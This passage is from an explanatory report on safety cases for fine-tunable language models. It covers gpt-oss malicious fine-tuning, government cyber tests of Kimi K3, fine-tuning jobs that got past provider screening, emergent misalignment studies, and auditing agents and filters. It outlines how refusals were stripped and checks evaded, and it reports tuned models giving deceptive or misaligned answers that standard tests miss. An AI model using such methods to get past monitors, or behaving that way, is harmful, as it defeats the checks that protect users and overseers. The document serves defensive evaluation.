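Here c is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, and k is its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. If θ′ is the model without safeguards, the gap is E(θ′) − E(θ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60% on WMDP and answers 5% of dangerous requests, so E is 0.03. After fine-tuning, it answers 95% of them and still scores 58% on WMDP, so E rises to 0.55 and the gap is 0.52.

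They applied this to Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. Effective dangerous capability grew substantially when the safeguards were removed, and the gap widened as the models got larger. The formula suggests that this happens because larger models have more knowledge, which raises k, but as long as the released model refuses, c keeps E close to zero whatever the value of k. A developer who tested only the released versions could wrongly conclude that a large model is as safe as a small one. A developer also can't assume that a small model's test results apply to a larger model in the same family.

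E is a rough measure. A model with no relevant knowledge that answers everything would get about 0.25, since guessing on WMDP scores 25%. The toolkit also only removes safeguards, without training the model in the harmful domain or giving it tools, so it underestimates W(θ).

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues saw no public sign that leading open-weight developers were testing models without their safeguards. Meta had not reported the methods or results of its model tests related to weapons of mass destruction, Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 contained only a brief safety evaluation, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation.

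### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI published a much more ambitious test in August 2025, along with the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

Their imagined adversary knows machine learning, has good training infrastructure, and can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This adversary's budget b is far larger than the data analyst's $1,000 in the cyber safety case. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close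 to zero without reducing general ability. For biology, they then trained the model on tasks related to creating threats while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" leaves out AI self-improvement, the third category of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, on the grounds that the model was too far from the danger level for fine-tuning to matter.

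#### Results in biology

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts on four tests that stand in for parts of that work.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
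| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused every question. A developer who looked only at that result would have missed that the model could exceed the expert score once it no longer refused.

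Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the practical multiple-choice questions and did worse on the other three tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

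The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, to test one effect of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect. It was much milder than the removal of nearly all relevant documents in *Deep Ignorance*.

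#### Results in cybersecurity

Training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed three points below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card OpenAI published with the release reports that no model solved any of the networks even with hints.

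The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped either. Most failures came from weaknesses that have little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. Other ways of drawing out the model's ability added at most four percentage points.

With repeated attempts, the model might have solved more challenges. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

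#### Comparison with other open-weight models

To estimate marginal risk in biology, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed it, by about three to five points on SecureBio's automated tests. Two stronger open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, came out partway through the study. OpenAI added them to its own comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

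On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss without malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was generally the most capable, and on TroubleshootingBench both versions of gpt-oss clearly outperformed the other models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

They did not fine-tune the competing models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated B. This error is cautious because it makes gpt-oss look worse in the marginal comparison. It does not affect the absolute claim.

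#### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the method. By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on finding errors in protocols, created a new test whose answers were not online, and tried stronger supporting software in the cyber tests. It declined to use that software in every evaluation because it expected little further gain.

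METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. Reviewers could only propose changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for OpenAI's approval, although it reports that this did not change its conclusions.

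METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI has not published the scores that would make a model High, and told METR that it has internal thresholds for biology without revealing them. This weakens the comparison with o3, which supports the absolute claim by a chain:

W(gpt-oss) ≤ W(o3) < T

According to METR, o3 had already passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception. An outsider can't tell whether o3 was far below T or just under it. The first link is also approximate, because the two models did about equally well on SecureBio's tests.

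OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. I know of no comparable developer study that gives a reviewer this much to examine. The cyber evidence is more convincing than the evidence for the other domain, because a model that scores zero on practice networks is far from being able to attack real ones unaided.

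### The Kimi K3 assessment

Governments can also test a model before its weights are released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23.

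ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that the Chrome browser uses to run web code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Another test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

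The assessors also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. They had switched off the safeguards of the US closed models, so they were comparing models that would all attempt these tasks.

AISI and CAISI measured what Kimi K3 could do in cybersecurity, and whether it would refuse, before anyone outside Moonshot could train it. They did not fine-tune the model, but removing refusals would probably have changed the cyber results little because it was already cooperating. A downloader could still train it on hacking tasks or give it better tools, so the scores are lower bounds on W(θ). The assessment doesn't cover biology, where a downloader might first have to remove refusals. Evaluators did this to the earlier Kimi K2.5 for less than $500.

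Even a lower bound can rebut a claim that a model is unable to do something. If Moonshot had claimed that Kimi K3 could not carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, the single success would have disproved it. An attacker can also keep trying, and at a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 90% of the time.

### The marginal risk argument

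The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is released.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, extends similar reasoning about marginal risk to closed models. He argues that freely available models have come so close to the frontier that the debate over Anthropic's Claude Mythos model no longer matters much. That goes too far if the remaining gap gives defenders several months to find and fix weaknesses.

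#### Small steps add up

Suppose that T is 60 on some scale of harm and that the best available model is at 45. Five developers in turn each release a model that adds three points. Every one of them can truthfully claim a small marginal risk, yet the fifth release reaches the threshold. In general, after n releases the baseline can be as high as

Bₙ = B₀ + nε

Nobody can recall released weights, so the baseline for marginal risk doesn't come down again. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. For example, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both cyber tests, so the developer of the next open-weight model could measure that model's marginal risk from a higher baseline.

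The gpt-oss study shows how quickly the baseline can change. OpenAI's model looked like a bigger advance when compared with DeepSeek R1-0528 than it did after Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released, though its own abilities had not changed. If developers rely on marginal risk, the least cautious of them can set the standard for everyone.

#### Choosing the right baseline

B should measure what an attacker can obtain. Closed models often score higher than open ones, but their providers filter requests and suspend users, and the public can't use the refusal-free versions that researchers test. In the toolkit's notation, a closed model with k = 0.8 that answers 5% of dangerous requests has an E of 0.04. An open-weight model with k = 0.6 and no refusals has an E of 0.6, so it would be far more useful to a criminal even though it is less capable.

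For this reason, the finding that gpt-oss mostly performed worse than a version of o3 without refusals supports the absolute claim but not the marginal one. An attacker might have got some of o3's help through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, but probably not all of it.

Test scores also leave out some of what makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it hallucinates. A release that matches existing models on every test could still add risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

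The harm that follows from a given ability can also change. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his position after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. He describes that month as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also sees more people and money going into fixing the flaws. A developer's estimate of B or T may therefore need revising even if no new model has come out.

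### What testers miss and what comes later

The gpt-oss researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, including exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. Their supporting software was simple, and other researchers have improved results by having a model divide its work among several helpers. An attacker might also benefit from training the model on the documents OpenAI filtered out.

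The threat model that OpenAI gave the reviewers also excluded attackers who build on someone else's retraining. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from those weights, with much of the expensive training already done. This is a realistic possibility for open-weight models, because companies routinely adapt and republish them.

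Later tools can also raise the worst case, since the released weights stay available while fine-tuning methods, datasets and supporting software improve. Let W₀ be the worst score the testers found, e the amount they missed and g the monthly gain from better methods. If the gain is steady, the claim expires after

t = (T − W₀ − e) / g

months. With T at 60, W₀ at 45, e at 5 and g at 1, that is ten months. The testers don't know e or g, but the formula shows why a model that only just passes is a poor candidate for irreversible release.

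A model's fixed weights do limit what it can do. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that extra cyber training achieved so little, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks. But better supporting software might also reduce failures such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. Wallace and colleagues tested only what was available in 2025, so their results can't show by how much.

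### How soon an inability claim may expire

An inability argument that is sound for one model can fail for the next. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones roughly indicates how long such arguments will remain available.

Several groups have measured this lag. The research organisation Epoch AI has published a series of estimates, collected in *Open-weight models*. The most recent is from Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI made a comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Raschka (2026) calculated the lag in days for individual models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

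| Date | Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. Lee and Barry's later figure does not necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because the two groups used different tests. The Decoder reports that AISI warns a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

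An average lag can hide earlier successes. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. About three months later, Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was much less reliable, but a safety case may depend on whether an attack is possible at all.

Open-weight models can already do some serious offensive cyber work. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes that had not yet reached users into working browser exploits for about $1,000 each.

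Closed frontier models have meanwhile moved well beyond The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168, and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. A setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, which made the network easier to enter than AISI had intended.

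AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer. The jump from no successes to complete success is a reason for caution when extrapolating from one model to the next. A developer who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on this network could have made an honest inability claim, but the same claim would have been false for GPT-6 Astra.

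An inability argument about cyberattacks is no longer plausible for the two Astra models. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold, the level above High. OpenAI defines Critical partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. A safety case for these models therefore has to rest on the safeguards around them and on keeping the weights secure.

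OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, one could match it by about May or June 2027, and the older GPT-6 Astra sooner. This projection is based on a recent lag and could easily be wrong by several months, especially since abilities sometimes improve suddenly. It also leaves out fine-tuning, which could help a downloader reach the same level earlier.

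Developers of open-weight models therefore can't reuse the cyber argument that supported gpt-oss in August 2025, when every model in the study scored zero on the practice networks without hints. They have to measure each new model with current tools and training methods, and leave enough room below the threshold for the improvements people will make to the copies over the following years.

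## Safeguards around a fine-tuning API

If an inability argument fails, a developer that keeps the weights can still argue that its service is safe, because the developer takes part in every stage of a customer's fine-tuning job. The table covers a job from the customer's application to the withdrawal of the model.

| Step | Claim it can support | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Vet the customer | The people who fine-tune are identifiable and have something to lose | A false identity, a stolen account, or an honest customer whose data does unexpected damage |
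| Limit the models and methods | The models on offer could not help with severe harm even without safeguards | A tuned version that crosses the harm threshold |
| Screen the training data | Openly harmful examples do not reach training | Harmless-looking data that makes the model harmful |
| Mix in safety examples or restrict the training | Ordinary jobs leave the safeguards mostly intact | A job that removes them anyway, by accident or design |
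| Test the tuned model | Customers do not receive versions that training made dangerous | Harmful behavior that the test does not bring out |
| Filter requests and answers | Harmful answers do not reach the customer, whatever the model writes | Harmful content that the filter does not recognize |
| Watch use and withdraw the model | Misuse ends soon after it begins | Serious harm before the provider notices |

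### Choosing the customers and the models

Vetting mainly makes a second attempt at misuse harder. A customer who has proved their identity risks losing the account and perhaps facing prosecution, while someone with a throwaway email address can return under another name. Identity checks don't stop well-meaning customers from weakening the model's refusals by accident.

A fine-tuning API also limits customers to some of the models they could make if they had the weights. The provider can narrow the range further by fixing the training method or capping the amount of data. A cap on data is weak protection, though, since ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

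Offering only less capable models protects more. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, ask companies to show that a fine-tunable model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. They argue that until tamper-resistant safeguards exist, releasing a fine-tunable model also means releasing its "evil twin." A provider that meets this standard doesn't need any of the later steps to prevent severe misuse. But a provider could not meet it for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can already break into a well-secured simulated network, so a fine-tuning service for that model would depend on the other steps.

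### Screening the training data

Providers commonly run a classifier over the training examples and reject a job that contains too many violations of their policies. In 2025, OpenAI did this, as did Amazon's Bedrock service, which let customers fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Google's Vertex AI did not, according to Murphy and colleagues.

Screening can stop honest mistakes and careless attackers, but it has not stopped determined researchers. In 2025, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, got harmful fine-tuning jobs past the screening of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and removed nearly all refusals from those models and from Google's. Its February report, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), covers GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three scored at most 6% for harmfulness on StrongREJECT before fine-tuning and above 80% afterward. *Jailbreak-Tuning*,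 published in November, adds GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jobs on these closed models cost about $50 on average, so the data analyst in the cyber safety case could afford 20 of them.

A better classifier would help only up to a point. Suppose a screen gives each example x a suspicion score s(x) and accepts the dataset D if

s(x) < c for every x in D

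The safety claim, however, concerns H(θ_D), the harm someone can obtain from the model after it has trained on the whole dataset. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) show that a dataset can make a model harmful even if every example in it is one that an honest customer might submit. They demonstrated this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in February 2025. Lowering c to reject such datasets would turn away honest customers along with dishonest ones. The same limit applies to filters that judge each request and answer separately.

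Their result covers only checks applied to one example at a time. Their experiments used multiple-choice questions, and they don't consider their method the most practical for an attacker. A provider could instead examine the dataset as a whole, although this is harder when the dataset is very large.

### Emergent misalignment

Screening also depends on the provider being able to predict what a model will learn from its data. Such predictions are unreliable because fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment.

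For the main experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while a tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

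Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues so suspect that the intent implied by the data matters as well as its content. A screen that checks only the code could miss a difference in intent.

The tuned models mostly continued to refuse openly harmful requests. A provider that tested only for refusals would probably have passed them.

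#### How common the effect is

The 20% figure probably overstates the effect. It comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they trained on insecure code showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

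Other data produces the effect more readily. Betley and colleagues describe later work in which bad medical, financial and sports advice led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. Other researchers have found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Even data with no apparent meaning can produce it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model could become misaligned too, even after numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had been removed.

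#### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes it to a few directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and correspond to a persona, or character. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

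By contrast, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt:

distance = 1 − cos(test prompt, average training prompt)

Tuned models tended to give more malicious answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

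A provider can use this finding without settling the dispute. It should test a customer's model on questions that resemble the customer's data in subject and format, because a standard set of general questions may be too different from that data to reveal the damage. Betley and colleagues likewise found more misalignment when they asked the insecure-code models to answer in the form of code.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), the latest account, still treats the cause as an open question. The researchers trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had changed, so a provider that reports only the overall rate could miss a large rise in deception. Control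 models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused it.

#### What this means for the safety claim

A safety claim for the provider's original model does not apply to a customer's fine-tuned version, because evidence that H(θ) is below the threshold puts no limit on H(θ_D). H must now include harm to people who never asked for anything harmful. For example, a bank's customer-service model might still refuse to explain how to build a bomb but give customers ruinous financial advice. The provider needs evidence about the tuned model or the checks around it.

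### Changing the training

The provider runs the training, so a customer can't leave out protective measures as someone with downloaded weights can. One example is the limit on changes to the first five tokens of an answer. A provider could apply it to every job, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for measures that prevent emergent misalignment but still let customers teach a model something useful. One adds a penalty to the loss:

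L = L_task + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

D is the KL divergence between the predictions of the model in training and those of the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was quite effective against misalignment, but it made it harder for the model to learn tasks that required very different behavior. Mixing in randomly chosen examples of good behavior let the model learn, but it reduced misalignment only moderately and made the answers less coherent.

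Choosing the examples carefully worked best. For each candidate, Kaczér and colleagues compared ℓ_bad, its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, with ℓ_good, its loss under the original model:

score = (ℓ_bad − ℓ_good) / (ℓ_good + ε)

The small number ε keeps examples with an unusually low ℓ_good from dominating. With invented losses of 3.0 and 1.0, for example, the score is about 2. An example scores zero if both kinds of model assign it the same likelihood, so training on it would do little to keep the models different. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made ordinary answers less coherent. The tests used small open models, so a provider would have to repeat them on its own models.

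Training less may also help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. For GPT-4o, smaller training steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because the open model they studied kept improving at its task after misalignment appeared. The right stopping point probably varies too much for a provider to use the same one for all customers.

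These measures support safety claims about accidents better than claims about deliberate misuse. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing training-time defences fail under persistent harmful fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues warn that some measures only hide emergent misalignment, so a model passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

### Testing the tuned model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job before the customer could use the model. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tried this on eight harmful models that had evaded OpenAI's existing checks and on five harmless ones, auditing each one 20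 times.

The agent caught 56.2% of the harmful audits at a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The standard test alone caught 19.4%, because some of the models seemed safe unless questioned in a particular way.

The 56.2% figure is fragile because the five harmless models had only 100 audits between them, so a 1% false-alarm rate is a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the same set-up caught only 6.2%, while one with fewer tools caught 45.3%. Ordinary harmful jobs would probably be easier to catch than these eight, though, and a newer model than the Claude Sonnet 4 used here might make a better auditor.

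Even a 1% false alarm rate creates a lot of work if attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious. The share of flagged jobs that are really malicious would be

(10 × 0.562) / (10 × 0.562 + 9,990 × 0.01) ≈ 5%

The provider would have to review about 106 jobs to find five or six attacks. That may be worth doing, especially since some of the harmless jobs in the study had unintentionally weakened the model's safeguards.

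An attacker whose job has a 56.2% chance of detection gets through 44% of the time. If the attacker tries again from a second account and the two results are independent, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.562², or 68%. The test is therefore more effective when vetting makes a second account hard to get.

### Filtering, monitoring and withdrawal

A customer's training changes the model but not a separate filter on its requests and answers, so the filter can still block harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses anything. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues write that a simple filter on answers would have stopped the attacks they used on closed models, and they criticise the developers for not applying one. This weakens their comparison with an evil twin, because a customer who can reach the model only through a good filter can't use all of its capabilities.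 They also warn that nobody knows how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks.

Filters designed to catch weapons instructions will probably miss much emergent misalignment because ruinous financial advice, for example, can look like ordinary financial advice. The customer may be the first to notice the problem.

The failure rates of the different steps can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If screening misses 30% of malicious jobs, testing misses 44% and the filter misses 10%, the combined system would then miss about 1.3%. If the failures overlap completely, it misses 10%, the same as its best step alone. An attacker who makes a job look innocent may get past several checks at once, and Davies and colleagues evaded checks on both training data and later use with the same approach. A safety case should therefore include the results of a test of the whole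 system by people who try to defeat all the steps together.

Monitoring can reveal patterns across many requests that a filter would miss, though Davies and colleagues note that a customer's traffic may include many unrelated, harmless requests. Once the provider finds misuse, it can suspend the account and delete the tuned model, but it cannot take back the answers already given. To support a safety claim, the provider therefore has to show that it would act soon enough. In the earlier invented example, a novice needed 200 answers and could get 10 a day, so the provider would have to notice and act within 20 days.

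### Which services are still open

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

OpenAI gives no reason in the notice. Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers by pointing to its newest models. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who quotes the email guesses that OpenAI wants to save money. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI considers fine-tuning unsafe.

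The choice of models had already narrowed. In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were open to fine-tuning in May 2026. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models separately and sets its own schedule. In February 2026, it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*; davevoutila, 2026). A model that customers can no longer fine-tune through OpenAI may therefore still be open to fine-tuning elsewhere.

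The next table shows what has happened to the commercial models in the experiments on removing refusals.

| Model | Year of the tests | Fine-tuning access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | Closed; OpenAI scheduled tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | Closed; same shutdown date |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 2025 | Microsoft extended training for existing customers in February 2026; at OpenAI, at most existing customers |
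| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 2025 | At OpenAI, active existing customers until January 6, 2027 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Open through Google's Vertex AI at the time of the tests |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 | Open through Amazon Bedrock at the time of the tests |

The entries for Google and Amazon describe 2025, and either company may have changed its models or screening since then. A reviewer should ask each provider for its current list of fine-tunable models, its policy on training data and the tests it runs on tuned models. The 2025 results justify demanding evidence about a newer service, but they don't show that its checks would fail in the same way.

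Closing a service to new jobs does not remove the models that customers have already made. OpenAI will keep running tuned models until it retires the models they are based on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027 as the date GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions leave the API. A harmful tuned model that passed the checks could remain in use until then, so the provider still needs to filter and monitor tuned models after it stops training new ones.

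## Writing the argument for each kind of release

A provider keeps control over a fine-tuning service but not over downloaded weights, so the same test results may justify offering the service but not releasing the weights. A safety case should make this difference visible by recording fine-tuning as a defeater and stating what the developer did about it.

### Recording the defeater

An entry such as "fine-tuning may weaken safeguards" is too vague to act on. Take an invented model, M, that refuses 98% of harmful requests in testing. It originally scored 68% on a four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge, and unlearning lowered the score to 31%. The developer's testers then fine-tune a copy, which refuses only 6% of the requests and scores 63% on the knowledge test. The entry for this result could read:

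> The claim that a novice cannot get help with a biological weapon from M relies on refusals and unlearning. One engineer with no training in biology spent $500 and a week fine-tuning M. The best fine-tuned copy refused 6% of harmful requests and scored 63% on the knowledge test. The fine-tuning data contained none of the tested facts. This issue was unresolved as of March 1.

This names the claim, the attacker's resources and the result, so a reviewer can judge whether the attacker is realistic. The sentence about the data shows that the rise from 31% to 63% is relearning. After correcting for guesses, the copy recovered

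(63 − 25) / (68 − 25) ≈ 88%

of the accuracy that M had before unlearning.

The test rebutted the claims that M's refusals survive $500 of fine-tuning and that unlearning removed the knowledge. It did not show that the copy could help a novice build a weapon. The broader safety claim is in serious doubt but has not been disproved.

### Five ways to deal with it

1. Remove the defeater with evidence. The developer can strengthen the safeguard and show that skilled testers no longer defeat it within the budget, or it can stop offering fine-tuning.
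2. Narrow the claim. "M refuses harmful requests" becomes "M refuses harmful requests from customers who use the original version". The narrower claim is true, but it says nothing about customers who fine-tune.
3. Move the weight to another claim. The developer stops relying on refusals and argues that filters catch harmful answers, or that M could not cause severe harm even after fine-tuning. The new claim needs its own evidence and has its own defeaters.
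4. Accept the remaining doubt and state it. This suits a question that nobody can settle before release, such as whether someone will invent a better fine-tuning method next year. The developer should explain why the doubt is tolerable and what would make it intolerable.
5. Withhold the release. The developer can delay it, offer a more restricted form of access or abandon it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends considering a changed or delayed deployment when safeguards don't adequately manage the risk.

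Narrowing the claim is the easiest of these to abuse, because a developer can keep adding conditions until almost any claim is true. A reviewer should check whether the narrowed claim still supports the decision to release. Acceptance can also be abused. A developer can reasonably accept the possibility that an attack exists, but it can't treat an attack that its own engineer carried out for $500 as a remaining uncertainty.

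### One model, two releases

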